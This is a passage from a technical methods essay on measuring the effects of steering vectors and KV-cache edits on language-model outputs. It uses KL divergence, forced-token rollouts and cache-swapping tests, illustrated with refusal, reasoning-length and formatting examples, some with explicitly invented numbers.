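Sun and colleagues take the sustained curve as evidence of a deep and persistent change in the reasoning and the answer. This interpretation also depends on where the responses came from. If the aligned model wrote them, high KL throughout shows that the base model would not have reasoned this way. If they are harmful and come from another source, high KL may show that the aligned model keeps shifting probability toward breaking off the response. Only this second result would be direct evidence that the training still protects the model after a bad start.

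Short responses also drop out of this average, so the curve could stay high partly because responses with low KL tend to end sooner.

### Why a curve might fall

In this invented case, a compliance vector is active at every token of a replayed harmful answer. The KL is 2 nats at the first token and about 0.02 around the hundredth. At least four explanations fit:

- The effect of the vector fades with position, so it would do little around token 100 of any answer.
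- The text has already settled what follows. After 99 tokens of compliance, both versions of the model expect more of it.
- Late tokens are so predictable that hardly any intervention would shift them much.
- The vector affects only the choice between complying and refusing, and the rest of the answer consists of other choices.

The original replay can't separate these, but changing the text or the vector can. The table adds three further replays, again with invented results.

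| Vector | Replayed text | KL at token 1 | KL around token 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Harmful answer | 2.0 | 0.02 |
| Compliance | Refusal | 2.0 | 0.40 |
| Compliance | Long preamble, then the decision | 2.0 | 1.50 |
| Formality | Harmful answer | 0.3 | 0.25 |

The preamble in the third row restates the question and defines its terms for 99 tokens, without indicating whether the model will help. The KL of 1.50 at the decision shows that the vector still has a strong effect this far into an answer. If the KL there had been 0.02, the leading explanation would have been that the effect had faded. This test works only if the unsteered model could still either help or refuse at that point, which the investigator can check from its probability of refusing.

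Moving the decision to token 10, 50 or 200 would show how quickly the effect fades, if it does. This is especially useful for an early-token intervention, because the steered positions stay fixed while the decision moves away from them. The KL at the decision then shows how far into the answer the cache carries an effect.

The formality vector in the last row is a positive control: it should have an effect at late tokens, because formal and informal writers choose different words throughout an answer. Its KL of 0.25 on the same harmful answer shows that the late tokens aren't too predictable to shift. A random vector is less useful here, because a low KL could mean either that the tokens are predictable or that the random direction does nothing.

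A second check on predictability uses the entropy of the unsteered predictions. Suppose a vector doubles the odds of one continuation over its only rival. If the two were equally likely before, KL(steered‖base) is 0.057 nats. If the continuation had a probability of only 0.01, the same doubling gives 0.004 nats, a fifteenth as much. A falling curve may therefore reflect falling uncertainty rather than a weaker effect of the vector on the odds. To test this, the investigator can pick late positions where the unsteered model is about as uncertain as it was at the first token. If the KL is low even there, predictability doesn't explain the fall.

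The KL of 0.40 on the refusal, in the second row, suggests that the vector makes the model more likely to abandon a refusal partway through. The investigator can confirm this by looking at which tokens gained probability. The vector would then affect choices late in an answer, but this didn't show on the harmful text because the model was already committed to complying there, which left the vector little to change. If the KL on the refusal had also been 0.02, it would be hard to choose between the two remaining explanations. The refusal might have committed the model just as firmly, or the vector might not affect the ordinary wording of either text.

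The Alpaca curve from Xiong and colleagues can't replace these replays, because both the prompt and the answer differ. It shows that the early peak is larger when the request is harmful, which fits a vector that acts mainly on the decision to refuse, but it leaves open what the vector would do if that decision came later.

Even if the KL really is zero late in an answer, the internal states of the two models may differ. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserts the tokens that normally mark the start of the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer, then tests whether a linear classifier can detect harmful content from the hidden state there. Harmful content was easier to detect the later these tokens were inserted, and much harder to detect at ordinary answer tokens. So a model can hold information that is hard to detect at the position where it is currently writing. The experiments studied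 how a model represents harmful content, not how a steered model differs from an unsteered one, so they don't show that steering leaves hidden differences. But they do suggest also replaying the answer through both models with the start-of-turn tokens inserted late in it.

### What averaging by position hides

Averaging the divergence at each position across answers works well when the important token is at the same position in every answer, as with the first word of a refusal. Most content words appear at different positions in different answers.

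Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Steer Where It Matters*, studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images and sometimes describe objects that aren't there. They first measured how much each token in an answer depends on the image. They took an answer that the model had written with the image, replayed it with and without the image, and recorded the change in each token's log-probability. The change was tiny for most tokens and large for a small share of them, which were scattered along the answer. In the data they used to build their steering vectors, the log-probabilities of the most affected 5% of tokens changed by at least 3.0 nats in Qwen2.5-VL-7B and 2.3 nats in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which are factors of about 20 and 10 in probability.

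They also computed the KL between the predictions with and without the image. On calibration data, its mean was 0.09 nats and its standard deviation was 0.29. KL can't be negative, so a standard deviation three times the mean implies that a few values were very large.

After the image-removal experiment, Zhang and colleagues compared two ways of steering on a fixed, unsteered answer. Both used the same direction and layers. One applied a constant strength at every token. The other used labels from the AMBER benchmark to steer more strongly at tokens that name objects, whether real or hallucinated, and more weakly elsewhere. They measured how much steering changed each token's negative log-probability, which rises when the token becomes less likely.

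Constant steering shifted many background words and also disturbed words for objects that really were in the image. With the label-guided schedule, the shift fell mainly on the object words, partly because the schedule steers more strongly at those tokens. The result for constant steering is more informative because it applies the same strength at every token, yet it still shifted predictions at particular words well past the opening.

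Averaging by position can make such shifts almost disappear. Suppose a vector produces a KL of 0.5 nats at the first token of every 100-token answer, 4 nats at one object word, and zero elsewhere. If the object word is equally likely to fall at any position from 21 to 100, the averaged curve starts at 0.5 nats and is 4/80, or 0.05 nats, from token 21 onwards. The tail looks negligible next to the early peak, although it contains 4 of the 4.5 nats in each answer and no answer has a KL of 0.05 nats at any token.

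The investigator can avoid this mistake by summing the KL separately over the opening and the rest of the answer, instead of comparing only the height of the curve. Lining up the answers at the object word and averaging by distance from it would make the 4-nat shift visible. So would grouping tokens by type, such as object words, punctuation and the first words of sentences.

Zhang and colleagues also provide some evidence that these scattered tokens matter for behaviour. In free generation, they compared a fixed steering strength with one that rises when the image has a large effect on the next prediction, using the same vectors for both. With the varying strength, LLaVA's hallucination score on AMBER fell from 28.1 to 19.7, and its coverage score, which measures how much of the image the answer covers, rose from 44.5 to 51.8. For Qwen, hallucination fell from 20.0 to 16.7 and coverage rose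 from 48.9 to 51.2. The two schedules may differ in total strength, so part of the gain could come from steering less overall.

An intervention on early tokens could have a large effect, through the cache, on an object word 60 tokens later, even though it can't adjust its strength at that word. Averaging the divergence by position could easily hide this effect.

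## Testing whether the early shift decides the answer

A KL of 2 nats at the first token means that an intervention changed which word the model is likely to write first, but the rest of the answer may not depend on that word. For example, one vector might make the model open with "Sorry" instead of "First", and another might make it open with "Sure" instead of "Certainly". If the probabilities are the same in both cases, the KL is too. But the first vector probably turns a helpful answer into a refusal, while the second may change only the opening word.

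The KL leaves out how often each opening leads to the outcome we care about. For a given prompt, let *r*(*v*) be the share of unsteered answers opening with token *v* that end in a refusal. The overall refusal rate is the average of *r*(*v*), weighted by the probability of each opening. If the intervention acts only through the first token, it changes these probabilities but not *r*(*v*), so the refusal rate changes by

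Σᵥ (*P*(*v*) − *Q*(*v*)) · *r*(*v*)

where *P* is the steered distribution over first tokens and *Q* is the base distribution. The change is zero if every opening leads to a refusal equally often, however large the KL.

A small KL is more informative than a large one because it limits how much the rate of any outcome can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the change is at most √(KL/2), where KL is the sequence KL in nats. A sequence KL of 0.02 nats therefore limits the change to 10 percentage points. At 2 nats the limit is 100 points, so the inequality no longer constrains the change.

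A large divergence may not change which token the model writes. In *Sparse but Critical*, the Qwen team looked at positions where the JS divergence between a base model and the same model after reinforcement learning was above 0.1. At about 30% of them, both models had the same most probable token, so greedy decoding would pick the same token with either model.

### Forcing the token and comparing rollouts

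To find out whether the first token matters, the investigator writes it into the unsteered model's answer and lets the model continue. The test takes four steps:

1. Use the replay to find the tokens whose probability changed most, such as "Sorry" and "First".
2. Append one of these tokens to the prompt and sample many rollouts from the unsteered model. Do the same for each of the other tokens.
3. Sample the same number of ordinary rollouts with and without the intervention.
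4. Classify every answer by a rule chosen in advance, such as whether it refuses, and compare the rates.

The table gives invented results for one prompt, with 200 rollouts per row. The first-token probabilities come from the earlier three-token example, where steering raised "Sorry" from 0.05 to 0.80 and lowered "First" from 0.80 to 0.10 and "Here" from 0.15 to 0.10. The table uses Wilson intervals, which work better than the simplest formula for rates close to 0% or 100%.

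| Model | First token | Refusals | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | Sampled | 28 | 14% | 10–19% |
| Steered | Sampled | 160 | 80% | 74–85% |
| Unsteered | "Sorry" | 194 | 97% | 94–99% |
| Unsteered | "First" | 18 | 9% | 6–14% |
| Unsteered | "Here" | 22 | 11% | 7–16% |

For this prompt, changing the first word from "First" to "Sorry" raises the refusal rate by 88 percentage points, give or take about 5.

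The forced rollouts can also be used to predict how often the steered model would refuse if only the first word mattered. Weighting the refusal rate for each forced first word by the steered model's probability of choosing that word gives 0.80 × 97% + 0.10 × 9% + 0.10 × 11%, or 79.6%. The steered model refused 80% of the time. The margin of error on the difference between these two rates is about 6 points, so the first word accounts for nearly all of the 66-point rise, though something else could still have an effect of a few points. If the steered model had refused 95% of the time, something other than the first word, such as the altered cache, would have had to account for about 15 points.

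The same calculation with the unsteered probabilities gives 13.7%, compared with 14% in the ordinary rollouts. These two numbers can differ only through sampling noise, so a large gap would suggest a bug. A common bug is forcing the wrong version of a token, since "Sorry" with and without a leading space are usually different tokens.

For a single prompt, forcing "Sorry" has the same effect as the model sampling it, so the investigator could instead sort the ordinary rollouts by their opening word. But only about ten of the 200 would start with "Sorry". Sorting is also misleading when it pools many prompts, because an unsteered model probably opens with "Sorry" mostly on the more harmful requests, which it would tend to refuse anyway. Forcing every opening on every prompt avoids this problem.

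Sometimes the first token is too ambiguous to decide the answer. "I" can begin either "I can't help with that" or "I can help with that", which first differ at the second or third token. If forcing "I" has little effect, the investigator should try forcing the first few words before concluding that the opening doesn't matter.

### How many rollouts and how many prompts

The example needed only 200 rollouts per row because the effect was large. About 100 rollouts per condition give an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference between two rates near 50%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 5-point difference takes about 1,600.

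These numbers apply to rollouts from one prompt. A claim about prompts in general requires testing many prompts, and extra rollouts can't make up for having too few. Suppose an investigator tests 100 prompts, and the model always refuses half of them and never refuses the rest. Running 20 rollouts per prompt, or 2,000 in total, then gives no more information about the overall refusal rate than running one per prompt.

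Vitenko first averages the samples for each question. A bootstrap then repeatedly draws questions at random with replacement, recomputes the difference between the two methods each time, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Each draw keeps both methods' results for a question together, so differences in difficulty between questions partly cancel out.

Two of Vitenko's results show how much the number of questions matters. On 150 questions with one sample each, steering changed accuracy by −4.7 points, with an interval from −13.8 to +4.5. With four samples for each of the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, the change was −0.82 points, with an interval from −1.42 to −0.21. The smaller set's results were also noisier because it consisted almost entirely of questions the model didn't always solve.

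### A vector that mostly chooses the first word

Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues applied this kind of test to maths reasoning in *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2026). They kept a model's weights fixed and used reinforcement learning to train a single steering vector at one layer, rewarding correct answers. They repeated this for each layer of two models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama3.1-8B-It, and measured mean accuracy on six maths benchmarks, including MATH500 and problems from the AIME, an American school competition.

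In the Qwen model, adding a vector at only the last layer closed more than half of the gap between the base model and full training. This vector's effect is relatively easy to study because it can't influence later tokens through the cache.

To see which tokens the vector would make more likely, Sinii and colleagues multiplied it by the matrix that turns hidden states into logits. The best match was "To". They then measured the change in next-token probabilities on 1,000 training prompts. The largest increases were again for "To", mostly at the first generated token, even though the vector was active at every token.

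A constant vector can have such an uneven effect because the change in a token's probability depends on its initial probability. Suppose the vector raises the logit of "To" by 2, which multiplies its odds by about 7.4. At the start of an answer, where "To" is a natural opening, its probability might rise from 0.30 to 0.76. In the middle of a sentence, it might rise from 0.0001 to 0.0007, which hardly matters.

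Sinii and colleagues then appended "To" to every prompt and ran the base model without the vector. Accuracy rose by 10–11 points with both greedy decoding and sampling. This was about 75% of the gain from the vector, which was trained on thousands of sampled answers.

The vector may get less than 75% of its gain from the first word, because forcing makes "To" certain while the vector only makes it more likely. With the invented probabilities above, the vector raises the probability of "To" by 0.46 and forcing raises it by 0.70. The vector would then get about two thirds of the forced gain through its first word, or roughly half of its own total gain. The rest would have to come from its direct effect on later tokens. To divide up the gain exactly, we would need the actual probabilities of "To" with and without the vector.

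The result for Llama was weaker. The last-layer vector closed only a modest part of the gap to full training, and it didn't closely match any single token. It mainly raised the probability of "Step" at the first position, and forcing "Step" there improved the base model. With greedy decoding, forcing the word worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest this is because the vector also disturbs later tokens, where it isn't needed. When they repeated the experiment with vectors trained on a different dataset, the same two words ranked highest.

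### Swapping tokens throughout an answer

In other cases, no single word has this much influence. The Qwen team tested this in *Sparse but Critical* by having two models write one answer together, a method they call cross-sampling. The models were Qwen2.5-32B and a version of it trained with reinforcement learning. The main model chose each token unless the JS divergence between the two models' predictions on the text so far was above a threshold, in which case the other model chose it.

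They ran this in both directions, inserting the trained model's choices into the base model's answers and vice versa. They also capped the number of swaps, and once an answer reached the cap, the main model finished it alone. The table shows how many swaps it took to roughly match the other model's accuracy for two training methods, SimpleRL and DAPO. It doesn't count swaps where both models would have written the same token.

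| Benchmark | Training | Inserted tokens from | Changed tokens per answer | Share of answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 38 | 3.9% | 8.2% | over 25% |
| AIME 2024 | SimpleRL | Base model | 29 | 5.0% | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Trained model | 280 | 7.8% | 8.2% | over 44% |
| AIME 2024 | DAPO | Base model | 173 | 10.1% | 44.8% | under 8.5% |
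| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Trained model | 13 | 1.5% | 5.3% | over 14% |
| AIME 2025 | SimpleRL | Base model | 31 | 4.7% | 12.7% | under 4% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Trained model | 230 | 6.5% | 5.0% | over 33% |
| AIME 2025 | DAPO | Base model | 181 | 9.9% | 32.0% | under 4.5% |

Even when only a small share of tokens changes, there can be many of them. For DAPO on AIME 2024, the base model needed 280 of the trained model's tokens per answer. Accuracy rose and fell smoothly with the number of swaps. The first few swaps had a measurable effect but didn't produce the whole gain, so changing only the opening would probably recover only part of what this training achieved.

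The base model's replacements were mostly reasonable words that a reader might consider interchangeable with the originals, but they gradually led the trained model to wrong answers. So a reader can't reliably tell which high-divergence tokens affect the answer by judging whether they look important.

In one case, the mixture did slightly better than the trained model, at just over 14% on AIME 2025 against 12.7%. This is weak evidence that mixing helps, because each AIME set has about 30 problems and the difference amounts to less than half a problem. Sampling 32 answers per problem doesn't increase the number of problems. The differences in the main results are much larger.

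Cross-sampling shows that the high-divergence tokens are sufficient as a group, but it doesn't show that each one matters. Many of the 38 swaps in the first row could make no difference. The trained model also chooses each token based on the preceding text, so its tokens can respond to mistakes the base model has just made and aren't just a fixed list of useful words.

To find out which positions matter, the investigator can run the forced-token test at one position at a time. The investigator keeps the stored answer's text before that position, forces either the original token or the alternative, and samples the rest from the unsteered model. Testing the five positions with the highest KL, with two tokens each and 100 rollouts per token, takes 1,000 rollouts. Because these positions can be anywhere in the answer, the test can find a decisive word at token 80 that an average by position would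 miss.

### Large shifts that change little

*Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (Kim and No, 2026) provides the clearest counterexample. Kim and No ranked the possible first tokens for each GSM8K question by their probability in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, forced each of the top 20, and let the model finish the answer normally. The most probable token had an average probability of 0.653, and the twentieth had 0.000013, about 50,000 times less. Yet the model answered correctly 87.69% of the time when it started with the most probable token and 85.41% of the time when it started with the twentieth.

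Forcing a token is an extreme shift in the distribution. The KL from the base model to a distribution that always picks one token is −ln of that token's base probability. For the twentieth token, this is at least 11 nats on average, more than five times the KL in the "Sorry" example, but forcing that token changed accuracy by only 2.3 points. Reliably detecting a difference this small would take about 3,500 independent rollouts per condition.

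The first token still affected the text. Kim and No removed it from each answer, compared the meaning of what followed, and found that different first tokens led to different kinds of continuation. Even forcing the twentieth token every time produced more varied continuations than ordinary sampling. On these questions, the model could apparently reach the correct answer by several routes, so forcing the same token can change the method of solution a lot but the final number very little.

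Forcing "To" raised accuracy by 10 points in one experiment, while forcing much less likely words barely lowered it in another. Post-training may explain part of the difference. The first experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model, while Kim and No used an instruction-tuned model in the second. They also compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma4-31B on GSM8K. The base version spread its probability more evenly over first tokens, but its accuracy fell as they forced less probable ones. The tuned version concentrated its probability on one token, and its accuracy barely changed.

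This suggests that a tuned model has learned to solve a problem from almost any opening, while a base model depends more on starting the right way. The weaker result for Llama3.1-8B-It, which is also instruction-tuned, fits this explanation. But the two papers used different benchmarks, and GSM8K is much easier than the AIME, so difficulty could explain some of the contrast.

The first word may still be important in tuned models generally. "First", "Let" and "To" all begin a solution, while "Sorry" begins a refusal. A tuned model may easily recover from an unusual start to a solution and still almost never help after an apology.

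Formatting is another common source of large shifts with little effect on content, and it accounted for most of the differences that Kempf and colleagues found at high-KL tokens. They found tables in 0.7% of answers from the stable version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 13.9% of answers from the preview version. The token that opens a table decides the outcome if the test measures whether the answer contains a table, but it may have no effect if the test measures whether the answer is correct.

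Kempf and colleagues also had a language model compare whole answers from the two versions, which revealed broader differences, such as the stable version's conversational tone and preference for narrative. They suggest that single-token methods may be inherently poor at detecting such differences. A forced-token test can also miss them if the investigator chooses a narrow outcome, so it helps to read some rollouts from each condition before deciding what to measure.

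### Whether the intervention has to come early

Even if changing the first token changes the answer, the effect may not depend on that position. The same change might work just as well at token 50 if the model hasn't yet made the relevant choice.

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) tested an intervention for which early timing did matter. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state down into many features, only a few of which are active at once, to look for features that are more active when a prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning. They then told the model to answer directly without explanations and strengthened one or a few of these features only at the first generation step.

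Strengthening a single feature in LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct raised its accuracy on GSM8K from 24.5% to 73.3%, close to the 79.3% the model reached when the prompt asked for reasoning. The average answer grew from 17 tokens to 83. In one example, the unsteered model's most likely first tokens were numbers and symbols, such as "16" and "$". With steering, the most likely first token was "Let", which often begins a step-by-step solution.

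He et al. also applied the intervention at a single later step and varied which step they used. Intervening earlier had a stronger effect. With one feature, most of the effect disappeared after the first step, and accuracy soon returned close to the unsteered level. With ten features, the effect weakened more gradually.

The prompt makes this result hard to generalize. A direct answer may be only about three tokens long, so a later intervention often comes after the model has given its answer or the response has ended. The test shows that the intervention has to come before the model commits to a number, which happens almost immediately in this setting. It doesn't show that the first token would still be special if the choice came later. It also doesn't show that "Let" causes the reasoning. To test that, we would force "Let" in the unsteered model and compare its accuracy with the 73.3%.

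The same intervention also shows why a change in the text isn't enough to conclude that the answers are better. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it lengthened Qwen3-4B's average answer from 8 tokens to 418, but accuracy fell from 32.8% to 27.7%. The early change led the model to write out its reasoning, but this reasoning didn't help it find the correct answer.

Kim and No provide some evidence from training on whether timing matters. During reinforcement learning on GSM8K, they made a small Qwen model try a wider range of tokens at one position. Accuracy after training was 86.28% when this position was the first token, 85.29% when it was the second, and 85.37% when it was the position among the first 64 tokens where the model was most uncertain. Ordinary training gave 84.53%. Accuracy was highest with the first token, but one percentage point on GSM8K is only about 13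 questions, so these differences could partly be noise.

VERS shortens reasoning by adding a vector at paragraph breaks. Vitenko compared four starting points for this steering on 200 questions, with one sample per question, and found that starting early made little difference. Unsteered answers averaged 3,856 tokens.

| Steering starts after | Mean length | Tokens saved | Accuracy change (95% interval) |
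|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | 1,981 | 48.6% | −4.0 points (−9.9 to +1.9) |
| 256 tokens | 1,870 | 51.5% | +2.5 points (−2.6 to +7.6) |
| 512 tokens | 2,049 | 46.9% | −1.0 points (−5.8 to +3.8) |
| 1,024 tokens | 2,152 | 44.2% | +1.5 points (−2.3 to +5.3) |

Starting the intervention 1,024 tokens late still saved 44% of the length. All the accuracy intervals include zero and overlap widely, so the test doesn't show that any starting point is better for accuracy.

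This doesn't contradict the result for step-by-step reasoning, because the two interventions differ in more than their timing. VERS adds its vector again at every later paragraph break, so it still has many chances to affect the text when it starts late. Even the earliest setting begins at the first paragraph break, so it doesn't test the effect of changing the first token. VERS also targets the recurring choice of whether to stop and check the work so far.

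That choice is less common at the start. In another test by Vitenko, 16% of the first five paragraphs of unsteered answers began with an expression of doubt, such as "Wait", compared with around 40% of later paragraphs. On a set of mostly hard GSM8K questions, the model settled on an answer after a median of about 540 tokens of reasoning, then continued for another 2,388 on average. There is therefore little checking for a vector to discourage in the first few hundred tokens.

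A one-time change in the middle of an answer can also influence the next step if it comes at the right moment. Vitenko took 200 paragraph breaks where the original answer continued with "Wait", added a weak vector once at each, and sampled eight continuations of 60 tokens. Without the vector, the next paragraph began with doubt 96.5% of the time. A vector that favoured continuing the solution lowered this to 74.2%, while a random vector of equal length left it at 94.1%. Sixty tokens are too few to show whether the rest of the answer changed.

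## Separating the effect of changed words from the effect of changed internal states

Forcing the opening words shows what they do in an unsteered model. In a steered run, the model continues from the same words but also reads altered entries in its KV cache, which may strengthen the effect of the words, weaken it or make no difference. To measure the two influences separately, the investigator tests four conditions, pairing an opening from a steered or an unsteered run with an altered or a clean cache.

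### Building the four conditions

Suppose a vector meant to cause refusals is active at positions 40 to 44, which hold the last token of the prompt and the first four tokens of the answer. The predictions at these positions determine the tokens at positions 41 to 45, so the opening has to include all five. If it stopped at position 44, the vector would still directly affect the first freely generated token, and this direct effect would be counted as an effect of the cache.

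The test then takes four steps:

1. Sample one five-token opening with the vector on and another with it off, and store both as token IDs.
2. Run the prompt and the steered opening through the model twice, once with the vector at positions 40 to 44 and once without it, and save the cache each time. Do the same with the unsteered opening.
3. From each of the four caches, sample the rest of the answer with the vector off.
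4. Repeat this with many openings and prompts, and classify every answer by the same rule.

Position 45 isn't steered, but its keys and values still differ between the two caches because it attended to the altered positions before it. If the investigator replaced only the entries at positions 40 to 44 with clean ones, the entry at position 45 would still hold some of the vector's effect. It's therefore safer to rebuild the whole cache than to replace single entries.

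Two of the conditions can also be used to check the code, because their refusal rates should match those of ordinary runs. Steered words with an altered cache should match a run with early steering, and unsteered words with a clean cache should match an unsteered run.

### Reading the four rates

The refusal rates in this table are invented.

| Opening words | Clean cache | Altered cache |
|---|---|---|
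| Unsteered | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Steered | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The steered words alone add 0.60 to the refusal rate, and the altered cache alone adds 0.10. If the two effects added up, the rate with both would be 0.80. The actual rate is 0.85, so the interaction between them is 0.05 (0.85 − 0.70 − 0.20 + 0.10).

Because of the interaction, the effect of the altered cache depends on the opening. It adds 0.10 to the refusal rate after an unsteered opening and 0.15 after a steered one. The 0.15 is more relevant to the original steered answers, because their refusal rate would fall by that much if we erased the altered states right after the opening. The 0.10 measures how much the altered states increase refusals without the steered words. It may understate what they can do, because an opening such as "First, you should" already makes the model likely to help.

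An interaction this small may come from the choice of scale. The steered words multiply the odds of a refusal by 21 (from 1/9 to 7/3), and the altered cache multiplies them by 2.25. Multiplying the original odds by both factors predicts a refusal rate of 0.84, close to the observed 0.85. So the 0.05 does not show that the words and the cache reinforce each other through some special mechanism.

A small interaction would also take many rollouts to detect. With 200 independent rollouts per condition, the margin of error on the interaction is about 11 percentage points, and detecting a true interaction of 5 points with 80% probability takes about 1,800 per condition. A large interaction would be more informative. If the refusal rates were 0.10 with neither change, 0.15 with the words alone, 0.12 with the cache alone and 0.80 with both, the model would usually abandon a refusal unless the cache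 was also changed.

The results also depend on the length of the opening. During the rollouts, the altered cache might change the twelfth token of an answer, and that token might then change the rest. With a five-token opening, these changes all count as an effect of the cache, but a twenty-token opening includes the twelfth token in the fixed text, so its influence counts as an effect of the words. Repeating the test with openings of 5, 20 and 100 tokens shows how far into the answer the altered cache still affects predictions. If the cache still adds 0.15 after 100 identical tokens, its effect lasts at least that long.

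A long opening would also be useful for testing Zhu and Zhu's result that brief steering changed the format of a final answer after a stretch of reasoning. The investigator would save all the reasoning from a steered run, rebuild a clean cache from it without steering, and let the model write only the final answer. If the model put its answer in a box as often as it did in the steered runs, the words of the reasoning would be enough to explain the effect.

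### The replay version

With 100 prompts and 200 rollouts per condition, the full test needs 80,000 answers. A version that uses replay takes less compute. The vector is on at positions 40 to 44 in one pass and off in the other. The investigator computes the KL only for predictions made from position 45 onwards, where any difference above the rounding noise comes from the cache.

Each replay compares an altered cache with a clean one. Replaying answers with unsteered openings corresponds to the first row of the table, and replaying answers with steered openings corresponds to the second. Replays can't compare the two rows, so measuring the effect of the words still requires rollouts.

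Small effects of the cache are also easier to miss in a replay than in rollouts. For the refusal rate on one prompt to rise from 0.70 to 0.85, the KL divergence between the distributions over whole continuations must be at least 0.06 nats. Spread evenly over 200 tokens, that is 0.0003 nats per token, which is hard to distinguish from rounding noise. Rollouts are therefore better for detecting many small shifts that add up, although a replay works well for finding a strong effect at a few tokens.

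### When the cache holds no trace of the vector

A vector added after the last layer leaves the cache unchanged, because the model has already computed all the keys and values at that position. The model discards the altered state after making its prediction, and the next position starts from the embedding of the token it picked.

The last layer is therefore useful for a negative control. If the investigator runs the whole test with the vector added after the last layer, the altered and clean caches should be identical. The replay should then show zero KL at every later position, and the two columns of refusal rates should differ only by sampling noise. If the rates differ by more, the most likely cause is a bug, such as a vector that stayed on during the rollouts.

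Rebuilding the cache from text also removes the vector's direct effect on the cache. The entries depend only on the tokens, the model's weights and any interventions active while the model processes the tokens. If an unsteered model processes "Sorry, I can't" from a saved file, it computes the same keys and values as if a person had typed those words. A chat program therefore loses the altered states if it resends the whole conversation as text at each turn, but preserves them if it keeps the cache.

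An investigator can accidentally lose the effect this way, for example by saving steered openings as text and reloading them later. The opposite mistake is also possible, because software for running models often stores a text's cache and reuses it when the same text comes up again. A supposedly clean pass could then use altered entries from an earlier steered pass, so it's best to turn off cache reuse between passes.

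### The VERS cache test

Vitenko's test of VERS is a replay of this kind, covering 789 steered answers to hard questions (1.93 million tokens). VERS adds its vector at paragraph breaks, after layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen3-1.7B. In this test, the vector had the same magnitude as the hidden state. For each token, Vitenko divided its probability with the vector by its probability without it.

The median ratio was 793 for the roughly 1% of tokens right after a steered break and 1.00 for all the others, which only the cache could affect. Of these other tokens, 99.1% had ratios between 0.8 and 1.2, and only 30 out of 1.9 million had ratios above 10.

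This is strong evidence against a large effect of the cache on most of these tokens, but several things limit it.

The remaining 0.9% is about 17,000 tokens, or 22 in an average answer of roughly 2,400. Some of them may reflect only rounding noise, which a second unsteered replay would measure. But if even one or two of the 22 were real choices between different continuations, the cache could have changed how some answers ended. The ratios inside the band could matter too. If the probabilities of all candidate tokens typically shifted by 2%, the KL would be about 0.0002 nats per token, or 0.5 nats over 2,400 tokens. That is enough to allow a large change in the final outcome, but it doesn't mean one occurred.

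The vector was also active at every paragraph break, and VERS mainly affects whether the next paragraph opens with doubt. The model selects the opening word at the break, where the vector's direct effect hides any effect of the cache. The test therefore compares caches at almost every position except the ones the vector was built to influence. To measure the cache's effect there, the investigator could add the vector at only the first ten breaks, then measure the probability of "Wait" at the eleventh.

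The replayed text had also been steered. Replaying unsteered answers, in which the model often stops to check its work, would give the cache more chances to change the predictions.

Finally, the test used one small model and edited only about 24 positions per answer. Vitenko suggests that this sparse steering may explain why the edits don't build up. In a separate test on 120 questions, steering removed 99–100% of paragraphs that open with doubt, from the first paragraph to the fiftieth. A random vector of equal length, added at the same places, left the rate of doubt close to normal and didn't make the text more repetitive. This suggests that the cache can hold dozens of strong edits without damaging the answer. The 120-question test doesn't show whether the cache helped suppress doubt, because the vector acted again at every break.

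### One edit at the end of the prompt

Belitsky and colleagues edited the cache at the last prompt position. This edit had no direct effect, so any changes it caused must have started with the cache.

Average answer length across four reasoning benchmarks grew from 122 to 291 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B and from 74 to 294 for the smaller SmolLM2-360M. Accuracy on a set of school science questions rose for all six models tested, by up to five percentage points, so the longer answers weren't simply broken text.

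They also built edits from worked solutions in five styles and tried them on SmolLM2-360M with 20 science questions. The answers had the intended structure 95% of the time for both numbered steps and chains of "if" and "then", 90% for analogies, and 35% and 15% for the other two styles.

These results show that an altered cache can start a change in behaviour, but not that later tokens still depend on the edited entries, because the edit also changes the opening words. An answer that begins with "Step 1:" would probably continue with numbered steps even if the edit were removed after those words.

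The two styles that failed are consistent with this. In one, the model was supposed to state a strategy and then carry it out. Every answer began with "Strategy:", but half of those examined then repeated the word in a loop. In the other, the model was supposed to connect premises in square brackets to conclusions. Most answers opened with something in brackets but then didn't follow the format. Belitsky and colleagues suspect that the edit was too strong in the first case and that the second format is rare in training data. It's also possible that the edit mainly sets the opening, and the rest depends on whether the model knows how to continue from it. Forcing the unedited model to begin with "Step 1:" would test this.

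### Swapping whole caches between two models

Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, changed far more of the cache. They fine-tuned three models on 12 tasks with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. They then had the original model write answers using the fine-tuned model's cache, and vice versa. Both models were given the same prompt, so its words can't explain any difference.

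In one of the tasks, Qwen2.5-7B was fine-tuned to answer in German whatever the language of the question. When the original model received the fine-tuned model's cache for every prompt token except the last, 78–97% of its answers were in German, depending on the learning rate used in training. When the fine-tuned model received the original model's cache instead, it stopped answering in German. But after training with a much higher learning rate, 86% of the fine-tuned model's answers were in German even with the original's cache, so the behaviour no longer required the altered cache, although that cache was still enough to cause it in the original model.

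Habits such as answering in German or refusing harmless requests generally transferred through the cache, but new skills mostly didn't. For example, the original model never produced a fully correct record in a data-extraction task, whichever part of the cache it received. Loos and Eberle suggest that this kind of fine-tuning may work like steering that is stored in the model's representation of the prompt and activates something the model can already do.

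Part of their method is directly useful for studying steering vectors. To include the last prompt token without directly affecting the first word, they ran both models at that position, stored the fine-tuned model's keys and values, and took the first word from the original model's prediction. With a vector at position 40, an investigator can do the same by running that position twice, storing the keys and values from the steered pass and taking the first word from the unsteered pass.

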